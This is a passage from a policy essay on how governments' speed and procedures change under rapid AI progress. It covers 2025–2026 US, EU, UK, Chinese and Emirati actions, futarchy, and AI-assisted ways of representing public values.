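Democracies have trouble with information too. Farrell, Newman and Wallace worried that AI would deepen the polarisation of democratic debate, and American regulators already have to pick out real complaints from millions of fake ones. Still, AI looks better suited to filtering a democracy's excess of signals, many of them bad, than to recovering information that an autocracy may never receive because nobody wrote it down.

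The response-time sum suggests how much is at stake. Suppose AI halves the time needed to detect problems and to carry out decisions, but leaves the time for agreement alone. The democracy then takes

3 + 12 + 3 = 18 months

With AI, an autocrat who gets honest information takes 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 months, while one whose officials still hide bad news takes 18 + 1 + 3 = 22 months. The well-informed autocrat was almost twice as fast as the democracy before AI and is now more than two and a half times as fast. The badly informed autocrat falls further behind the democracy, taking 22 months against 18, compared with 25 against 24 before AI. AI therefore makes the autocrat's information problem more important. The democracy now spends two-thirds of its time reaching agreement, so people who want to rebuild democratic policymaking would look to save time there.

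### A much faster shock

None of these studies covers anything as fast as an intelligence explosion. Annual budgets show how governments behave over decades, but not what happens between one budget and the next. AI's time horizon now grows about tenfold in a year. If AI posed several new problems a year, the difference between an L-kurtosis of 0.45 and one of 0.52 would be almost no help in predicting which government would handle them.

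The pandemic is a closer comparison, since infections also grew exponentially and most governments reacted late. But epidemics are an old problem, so every health ministry already knew about quarantine, and scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Governments facing a new kind of AI system might not know what to measure, let alone what to shut down. They could still copy one another, as they did in March 2020, but if the first to act chose badly, the others would copy the mistake as quickly as they would a good decision.

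COVID-19 also threatened every country at once, and no country gained an advantage by having more of it. With AI, a government may suspect that the technology it wants to restrain is making a rival stronger. The lockdown studies can't show whether democracies or autocracies would restrain it in that situation. Reporters could find evidence of COVID-19 in crowded hospitals, but the early evidence about AI may exist only inside a few companies. A free press would then give a democracy less of an advantage, unless employees are willing and legally able to talk.

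When AI progresses this fast, the delay that both regimes share may matter more than the differences between them. At the current rate, AI's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold during the democracy's original 24 months and about twelvefold during the efficient autocrat's 13. The autocrat would face a much smaller change, but would still be carrying out a policy designed for far weaker systems.

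Correcting mistakes would then matter more than making the first decision quickly, if there was time to correct them. The pandemic came in waves, so a government that locked down too late in March 2020 could do better in the autumn. Democracies should do well in such conditions because opponents keep pointing out mistakes and voters can replace a leader who won't admit them. If an AI failure were irreversible, correction would come too late, and both kinds of government would depend on noticing the danger in time.

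## What governments changed under pressure in 2025 and 2026

Several governments had to deal with fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026, while budgets and pandemics give only indirect evidence of how they would cope with it. If rapid progress forces states to change how they make policy, the pace of AI should by now have changed who makes some decisions or how they are made.

Eight cases are relevant to this question. Four are American, because the United States has most of the leading AI companies and its government improvised the most.

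| Action | What pressed | Who decided | Legal instrument | How quickly | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: newest AI models in military use within 30 days (January 2026) | Fear of losing a military race | Defence secretary | Internal memorandum | Immediate order | Congress; testing officials, whom a new board can overrule |
| US: early government access to powerful models (June 2026) | Hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model | President | Executive order | Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos | Congress; the public |
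| US: withdrawal of two Anthropic models (12 June to 1 July 2026) | Report of a way round one model's safeguards | Commerce secretary | Private letter under export law | Reportedly 90 minutes to comply | Congress; other departments; customers |
| US: testing framework (August 2026) | Deadline in the June order | White House, security and Treasury officials | Unpublished document | 60 days | Congress; the public |
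| EU: delay to parts of the AI Act (proposed November 2025) | Late technical standards; pressure from industry | Commission, Parliament and member states | Amending law | Under nine months available | Groups that wanted a full impact assessment |
| UK: Cabinet committee and "Manchester Compact" (November 2026) | Fear of AI that improves itself | Prime minister | Administrative decision; proposed international agreement | Committee at once; compact in 2027 | Parliament, so far |
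| China: labels on AI-generated content (March 2025) | Spread of convincing fakes | Internet regulator and three other agencies | Ministerial rules | Six months from draft to final text | National legislature |
| UAE: AI system to help draft laws (April 2025) | Wish to make laws faster | Cabinet | Cabinet decision | Government hopes to cut drafting time by 70% | Voters; the advisory assembly |

### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

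On 9 January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). (His department has also used that name since September 2025.) In the six-page memorandum, he told officials to get the newest AI models to military users within 30 days of public release. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that speed would win it. At the current rate, AI's time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days and tenfold in a year, so a department that took a year to approve each model would always be using badly outdated ones.

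To meet the deadline, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted it to clear obstacles in testing, certification, contracting and the approval of software for military networks. Anyone who refuses a data request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

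This is restructuring, because testers who could once delay a new system now face a board whose job is to speed up its arrival. It is also the clearest case of a government changing its procedures because of competition. But the board cannot waive a statute, and a 30-day target doesn't show that any model arrived on time.

In *The 30-Day problem*, Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, takes the order as a sign that democracies can speed up within their existing laws. She contrasts this with China, where she says the government could choose an AI model on Monday and have it running nationwide by Friday. She gives no example of China doing so, and Chan and Zhao's account of constant bargaining among Chinese officials makes her claim hard to believe.

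The memorandum also directed officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two went to court. This dispute was already under way when Anthropic's models became a security problem.

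### The June executive order

On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave access only to selected partners. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and opposed most regulation, but his officials then drafted an order that would give the government early access to such models.

The draft executive order asked developers to share their AI models up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Trump pulled the draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed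 an order with a 30-day limit.

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic espionage, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. A separate clause states that none of this creates a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute.

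Congress was much slower than the president, who acted in eight weeks. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety testing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, relays a *New York Times* report that the bill was still stalled in late September, more than five months later, along with dozens of others, and that the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation until the following year.

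That comparison makes the executive look somewhat better than it should, because an order that requires nothing of companies has fewer opponents than a law. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that the administration felt it had to be seen to act but had little appetite for regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money and did not define a covered model, and that some of its tasks resembled ones in the Biden order that Trump had revoked a little over sixteen months earlier.

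### Two models withdrawn in an evening

Ten days after signing the order, the administration stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model, and Mythos 5, a restricted one. Amazon's researchers reportedly got past Fable's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use either model. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

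Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter could cover Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country.

Lawyers doubted that the law allowed this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns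 military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June.

Few people outside the Commerce Department had any formal say. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and were not required to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the action rested on an evaluation of the models' risks, but that a different part of the department carried out such assessments. Members of Congress asked questions only afterwards. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), sent six days after the shutdown, called the action a significant new use of export law.

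On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes the controls as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide after agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other companies could not use them to learn what the government would expect.

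A real emergency could justify this haste. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what Amazon's researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Even if the official was right, urgency explains only why Lutnick acted first. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government send Congress written findings within 48 hours of such an order, and that the order lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Officials could still act quickly under both rules.

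### A voluntary framework or a licence?

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request and after telling officials who the partners were. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration gave what Axios called the green light. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes officials taking over decisions about early access that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

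The framework that the June order called for was ready by about 1 August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release their products. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

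On 30 October government lawyers listed the 30 AI framework records they were withholding, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework takes up seven pages. Another seven are a draft executive order from May, which the lawyers cited as the record covering the programme's legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are emails and a letter telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The first of these messages dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was complete, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished writing the clearance procedure.

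In October the legal site Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* by Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Conner (2026) treats the framework as licensing in practice. He makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the president set the standard for new models, decide who gets them early and control when the public can use them. Because the rules are secret, a president could give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other, though Conner has no evidence that this has happened.

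Whether companies can really refuse depends on what refusal might cost them. Suppose that waiting for the government's review costs a company w days of sales, and that releasing without review carries a probability p of a shutdown lasting s days. If a day of waiting costs as much as a day of shutdown, the company does better to wait when

w < p × s

A 19-day shutdown like June's is shorter than the full 30-day wait, so the threat of one wouldn't be enough to make a company wait, even if it were certain. But Lutnick's letter had no end date. A company that feared losing a model for a year would wait if the chance of a shutdown was above 30/365, or about 8%. The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit on orders would therefore make the programme much closer to voluntary, provided that officials couldn't easily renew them. This calculation leaves out a company's wish to stay on good terms with a government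 that is also a large customer, which would make refusal even harder.

Kessler made the threat fairly plain when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now knew the government had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models". Conner's reading is therefore convincing for the few companies whose models come near the threshold. Unlike a normal licence, however, this arrangement has no published criteria or right of appeal.

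### Europe postpones its own rules

The European Union changed its AI Act by the ordinary procedure. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks decide on loans, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and in July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a pause as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

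The proposal would delay these rules until December 2027 at the latest. It would also delay rules for AI inside products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission also wanted to reduce paperwork for medium-sized companies and to replace companies' duty to train staff in AI with a weaker duty on governments to encourage such training.

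Parliament and the member states had less than nine months to agree before August 2026, when the original rules would otherwise have applied. The Act itself had taken 39 months. Parekh confirms in a summary that some of the main high-risk rules have been delayed. The same institutions can evidently move several times faster when a deadline is close and the change relieves companies of duties. The Commission saved some of this time at the start by publishing a shorter staff paper instead of a full impact assessment. Campaign groups complained that it had skipped the stage at which they could challenge its evidence.

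This mostly changed policy without restructuring how it is made. The exception was a proposal to centralise decisions by having the Commission's AI Office, instead of national regulators, supervise many systems built on general-purpose models. The delay also shows that a government can act quickly to postpone a response. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about twentyfold in the sixteen months between the old date and the new one.

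Europe has been slow to hire people to carry out the rules it kept. Parekh reports that the Commission appointed its 60-member scientific panel on the most powerful models only in June 2026, and that its AI safety unit has about 40 people. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model is released in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials to discuss AI, but they did not decide whether to toughen the rules.

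### Britain's committee and compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always control AI, because he feared that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

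A British prime minister can set up such a committee without asking Parliament, and its decisions bind all ministers as if the full Cabinet had made them. This could shorten P inside government, since departments can settle disagreements about AI at one meeting. It is a small restructuring at most, because the next prime minister can abolish the committee as easily as Burnham created it.

On balance, the compact may slow lawmaking. A parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. When Parliament could legislate would then depend on a negotiation among some of the world's most powerful governments. Germany has taken a more practical step by setting up an AI security institute, as LawAI reports.

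### What members of parliament talked about

Legislatures also discussed AI during this period. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms about AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the speeches that connected the technology with work. On a sample of 538 speeches, the model's choices matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

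Between 2023 and early 2026, speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of the total to 1.70%, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives

- 2023: 1.06% × 0.180 ≈ 0.19%
- early 2026: 1.70% × 0.338 ≈ 0.57%

Attention to AI and work therefore tripled, but only to about one speech in 175.

Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were to enable and invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to train workers, and 2.3% to compensate those who lose out. The radical left was the only party family that mainly wanted restrictions. Radical-right parties sided with business-friendly conservatives, although workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

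Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more inclined than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour enabling it, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. This matters for restructuring because the people best placed to change how a parliament works usually think it is coping.

The study covers speeches in the main chamber, so it misses committees, where much of the detailed work happens. It ends in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. It examines what politicians wanted to do about AI and jobs, but not whether they wanted to change parliamentary procedure. Still, it shows that legislators were treating AI mostly as an economic opportunity in the months before the American executive began to treat it as an emergency.

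### China's existing controls

China already had much of what the United States improvised in June. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their models with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the agency had registered 302 services. If officials dislike a model, they can withhold its registration without stretching an export law.

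The regulator also writes rules without going to the national legislature. In September 2024 it published a draft requiring labels on AI-generated content. It issued the final version with three other agencies in March 2025, and the rules took effect in September 2025. The public could comment on the draft, but nobody outside the government could vote on it.

Over the same period China moved away from passing a single comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. In October 2025 the legislature's standing committee instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a general article on AI, about seven weeks after the amendment's first reading. The Communist Party had already put science policy under a new central commission in 2023. Chinese policymaking on AI thus became more piecemeal without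 changing who held power.

Officials have been quicker to use AI than to change their procedures for it. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to check documents and pass on residents' requests. Some local legislatures use software to find regulations that conflict with national law, which may save weeks of reading but doesn't change who writes the law. In October 2025 China's central government published guidance for such projects, limiting AI to an assisting role and warning officials about made-up answers.

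### The Emirates' AI lawmaking

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious programme. In April 2025 its cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system that connects federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system would track how laws affect people and the economy, and suggest amendments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said it would make lawmaking faster and more precise. In June he announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026.

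The Emirati government hopes to cut the time it takes to produce legislation by 70%. By the earlier reasoning about partial automation, this is possible only if AI can take over at least 70% of the work. The target may be achievable in the Emirates, because the cabinet drafts federal laws and the rulers approve them. The Federal National Council can only advise, and the rulers appoint half of its forty members. The same target would be unrealistic in Brussels, where bargaining takes up most of the time.

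Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School told the *Financial Times* that the Emirates seemed to want AI as a kind of "co-legislator". Other researchers warned that such models still make things up. The 70% figure was a forecast made at the launch, and the AI system's cabinet seat shows little about how often ministers take its advice. If ministers came to approve its amendments without much thought, they would have handed over more of their judgment than any other government discussed here, though the same few people would still choose the system's goals.

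### Whether governments changed their procedures or bypassed them

The American government mostly bypassed its procedures. Congress kept all its powers over trade and technology but passed nothing. Instead, the president and two of his secretaries used an order, a memorandum and a letter to settle questions that a statute would normally settle. The first section called this kind of change displacement. It is not yet clear that it will last. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the next president could drop the testing framework just as quickly. The arrangement will be much harder to undo if companies plan their releases around it for several years.

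The strongest evidence that fast AI moves decisions to the executive comes from one country under one president, and the other democracies offer less support for the idea. In Europe, the elected parliament and a qualified majority of the 27 governments had to approve the delay. Burnham reorganized the executive but took no powers from Parliament.

Trump governs this way on many subjects. He signed more than 200 executive orders in 2025, most of them unrelated to AI, and imposed tariffs under emergency powers. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result for AI as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The quarrel with Anthropic may also have played a part in the shutdown. Lawfare notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the shutdown as proof that the Pentagon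 had been right to throw the company out. The export bureau's haste in June, which was out of character, also suggests that the quarrel mattered. The bureau had not added any organisation to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

Personality and grudges can't explain everything, though. Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms, to hold back GPT-5.6. Biden had also issued his main AI rules by executive order in 2023, using a Korean War law about military production to make companies report their safety tests. Two rival presidents both went around Congress, probably in part because it is slow. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too.

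Ordinary politics explains the Trump administration's actions well. Publishing a seven-page framework takes little time, so the pace of AI doesn't explain why the administration kept it secret. The government's stated reason is national security, which could justify hiding the details of hacking tests but is a weaker argument for hiding how a company applies or appeals. Officials also had a chance in July to tell Congress that they wanted a proper statute for the next emergency, but Kessler instead told a Republican congressman that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

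China and the Emirates made fewer changes to who holds power, largely because they had less need to. A government that already approves AI models before release and writes rules by ministerial decision has few obstacles to get around. Their record supports the institutional efficiency hypothesis only in showing that they could make rules quickly. Even so, the Chinese labelling rules took six months, about as long as Senator Kelly would give American agencies to write their first AI standards.

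Secrecy makes the comparison uncertain. China's Communist Party settles important questions in meetings and internal documents that it doesn't publish, so power over AI could shift substantially without outsiders noticing. Nobody outside the leadership can say whether China has a document like the American framework. That framework is also secret, but a nonprofit was able to sue for it, and government lawyers then had to list every page they were withholding, so the public knows its title, date and length.

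## What political argument about values would still decide

AI now forecasts about as well as the best people, which suggests that it could work out what is true and which policies would succeed, leaving people to argue only about what they want. A parliament debating a carbon tax would decide how much it cared about emissions compared with fuel prices, and AI would work out which policy fits that choice. Parliament would no longer need hearings on how far the tax would cut emissions. If people's goals change more slowly than technology does, legislatures could keep their slow procedures for setting goals and still respond quickly.

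This works only if goals and facts can be separated, and if people still reach their own conclusions about goals.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The clearest version of the split is futarchy, a form of government that no country has tried. The economist Robin Hanson designed it long before AI could make forecasts. Voters would elect representatives to define national welfare and measure it after the fact, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. Hanson's *Futarchy* gives the basic rule that a proposal becomes law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would increase expected welfare.

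Hanson (2000) thinks democracies adopt bad policies mainly because they ignore people who know better, and that markets are good at collecting what those people know. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* cites a study in which betting markets predicted American presidential election results more accurately than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight.

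The markets use bets that lapse if a condition isn't met. Let W be national welfare, scaled from 0 to 1, N a new policy and Q the status quo. In one market, people trade an asset that pays $W, but every trade is void if the government doesn't adopt N. A second market does the same for Q. Traders in the first market therefore only have to think about what would happen under N, and N becomes law if

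E[W | N] > E[W | Q]

where E[W | N] is the welfare that traders expect if the government adopts N.

Suppose a futarchy had considered banning leaded petrol in 1970. The asset trades at $0.58 on condition of a ban and $0.59 on condition of no ban, so the ban is failing. A doctor who has measured lead in children's blood expects welfare of 0.66 with a ban, and buys 1,000 of the asset on condition of a ban for $580. Others who know about lead also buy, the price rises to $0.62, and the ban becomes law. If welfare is later measured at 0.66, the doctor receives $660, a profit of $80. If the ban had failed, the doctor would have got the $580 back.

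Hanson adds several safeguards. For example, a proposer might pay a $100,000 fee and get back ten times as much if the proposal passed, and the price gap might have to last two weeks. Traders in another market would predict welfare as representatives will define it a year later, and their prices could block the proposal. That would catch some policies that look good only because of a mistake in the current definition.

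Under futarchy, which uses betting markets to choose policies, the time policymaking takes (P) would be little more than two weeks for any question about means. AI forecasters could do much of the betting. But bets on the rejected option are void, so nobody ever learns whether the market priced that option correctly. AI advisers have a similar weakness.

The prices may also mislead. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* points out that people with high vitamin D live longer partly because they tend to be richer and thinner, so a bet on their survival shows little about what vitamin D does. Similarly, traders might expect high welfare after a tax cut only because governments cut taxes in good years. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had considered this problem from the start. It arises when news that comes out after the prices have formed affects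 the decision. He proposes letting well-informed insiders trade and having market prices determine the decision within a short, fixed period. This should largely work in a full futarchy, but it works less well if the markets only advise ministers, which is how any cautious government would begin.

### What would be left to vote on

Representatives would still have many questions to argue about and decide, such as how much a gain to poor people counts compared with the same gain to rich people. One of Hanson's simple formulas adds up the square roots of different groups' incomes. Suppose policy A would raise a rich town's income from 100 to 121, while policy B would raise a poor town's income from 16 to 36. Policy A adds slightly more total income, but policy B scores higher under this formula, 16 to 15.

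| | Total income | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 + 16 = 116 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Policy A | 121 + 16 = 137 | 11 + 4 = 15 |
| Policy B | 100 + 36 = 136 | 10 + 6 = 16 |

A market that maximised total income would lead to A, while one that maximised the sum of the square roots of incomes would lead to B. Even if the traders agreed on every fact, the choice of formula would still determine which town gained.

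Representatives would also have to decide how much to discount the future. Hanson suggests a few percent a year. At 3%, a dollar of harm a century from now counts as about five cents. At 1% it counts as about 37 cents, roughly seven times as much. Representatives would have to decide whether foreigners and animals count, too. Hanson's illustration gives any person anywhere a weight of 10%, and allies, possible children and likely immigrants 50%. Legislators today can fund a flood barrier or cut foreign aid without stating a discount rate or a weight for foreigners, which is dishonest in a way but also lets people with different values support the same bill.

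### Values in the means

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that values and beliefs can't be separated so easily, partly because people care about how a government achieves its goals. If the measure of welfare included crime but not privacy, a government that followed the markets might search every home without a warrant.

Hanson proposes including rights in the formula, with a heavy penalty for each violation, and letting courts strike down policies that break constitutional guarantees. But if representatives can put actions into the formula, they can also use it to pass ordinary policies. In his example, they add a large bonus that counts only if the government builds a certain road. Traders would then have to agree that the road raised welfare as the formula defines it. Hanson would have courts reject definitions rigged in this way.

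Under futarchy, judges would have to distinguish values, such as "no searches without a warrant", from policies, such as "build this road". Many cases would be harder to classify. A region that the government has neglected for generations may see its road as a matter of justice. People would still have political arguments about means, but some of those arguments would move from a legislature to a court, where fewer people have a say.

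### Finding out what one wants

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas spent much of his career studying how citizens argue in public, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. In the late 1960s he criticised technocracy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* defines as governance by scientific experts and bureaucracy. He had already written an essay in 1963 on how science and politics should work together. In what he called the decisionistic model, politicians choose the goals and experts supply the means. In the technocratic model, the experts' findings leave politicians almost nothing to choose. Habermas preferred a "pragmatistic" model, in which experts, politicians and the public keep questioning one another. As people learn what is possible, they change their goals, and the new goals change what experts look for.

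Futarchy is decisionistic by design because it takes goals as an input. Habermas thought people could reason about goals as well as facts, and that they do so mostly when they face a real choice. Few Americans in 1923 could have said how much smoother engines were worth compared with children's health. Americans worked it out over decades of argument about leaded petrol. Pournaras and colleagues add that there is no established science for choosing what goal a government should optimise, and that people who deliberate together come up with solutions none of them had at the start.

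Hanson answers a similar complaint in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias. He argues that, according to standard decision theory, anyone who chooses consistently in effect ranks all outcomes on a single scale, so every consistent form of government needs such a scale. He adds that futarchy doesn't have to improve how people vote on values, as long as it doesn't make that voting worse.

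This is a good answer to the claim that parliaments avoid trade-offs. But it doesn't show that people can state their trade-offs in advance, and Hanson's procedure for writing the formula suggests that they can't. Representatives would start with something like GDP, then propose changes, defending each by pointing to real or imagined choices where the new formula did better. They would be arguing over concrete cases, much as Habermas wanted, but only before or after the decision. When technology changes slowly, representatives can think of most of the important cases in advance. If AI kept producing new ones, markets would often decide them using a formula written without them in mind.

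### Power over the formula

Lobbyists who now try to influence bills would try to influence the formula instead. In a debate with Hanson, the law professor Michael Abramowicz warned that a legislature might define welfare badly. Hanson acknowledges the danger but thinks democracies already make enormous errors about what policies will do.

Even a formula written honestly leaves things out. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of schools. Political pressure makes test scores the measure of success, so parties compete over how to raise them. Nobody campaigns on producing creative or well-rounded citizens, although many parents may want that more. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

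Hanson replies that paying teachers by test scores distorts their work because they choose where to put their effort and dislike risking their pay on an unreliable measure. Speculators, he argues, put no hidden effort into education and can tolerate risk, so the welfare formula could include very rough measures of things that are hard to count. For the beauty of city centres, he suggests that several independent commissions rank cities and that the formula use the median. He also points out on Overcoming Bias that votes are already a target that politicians in democracies game.

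However, votes have one advantage over any formula, because voters can punish a government for something nobody thought to measure, whereas a market can only respond to what is already in W. Hanson himself accepts that markets would favour policies that raise measured welfare by increasing measurement errors.

Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to real prediction markets, arguing that high stakes give people a reason to corrupt the information. Platypus Economics' *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (2026) describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 by betting on which words the president would say. Traders who suspect they are betting against such an insider may stop trading.

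This is less damaging to futarchy than it looks. Hanson wants insiders to bet because their bets reveal what they know, and hardly anyone can control a whole country's welfare the way the operator could control a screen. But he would also use smaller markets for decisions such as whether a city should build a stadium, and one official might well be able to change those results.

### Representing values at machine speed

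Some researchers want AI to speed up the voting half as well. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues gave a language model two jobs. It wrote statements that a group of people might endorse, and it predicted how strongly each person would agree with a statement they had never seen. An algorithm then chose a short list that left no sizeable group out. With n people and k statements, any group of

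n / k

people who share a view should have a statement that represents at least some of them well. For 100 people and five statements, that means any 20. In a trial about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 out of 100 people said that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly.

An AI regulator could act at once by using such predictions to guess what the public would approve. Edelman and colleagues consider this only part of a solution. A system that extrapolates from people's past preferences isn't accountable to them, and it assumes they won't change their minds when circumstances change.

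One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which record why people want something as well as what they choose. In a simple record of choices, three hours of compulsive scrolling counts as proof that somebody wanted to scroll. A thick model is meant to separate lasting values, such as friendship, from habits, fads and addictions. It would also show how one value supports another, so that an AI system could apply those values to a new situation and explain its reasoning.

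In the main experiment they cite, researchers asked Americans how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would consider when choosing a reply. Some began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended up caring about whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", a map of the values people think improve on others. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

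The figure is impressive, but the participants were judging a chatbot's advice and had nothing at stake if they lost. People who lose their homes or jobs may be harder to satisfy. The method also filters out what its designers regard as slogans or ideology. A devout Christian could reasonably reply that obeying the Bible was the value, and that the interview had replaced it with something vaguer. In that case, the filter's designers would have some of the power that Hanson gives to whoever writes the formula.

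Edelman and his co-authors also imagine a company whose AI obtains permits for a large construction project so quickly that the people it will displace can't respond. AI agents that represented the residents' values could negotiate immediately. The paper leaves open how such agents could remain democratically legitimate when they work too fast for human oversight. An agent that misjudged the residents could sign a thousand bad agreements before the next election, when an elected representative who made the same mistake might be voted out. A sensible first step would be letting the agents delay a project but not approve it, because residents can lift a delay more easily than they can rebuild a neighbourhood.

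### The Habermas Machine

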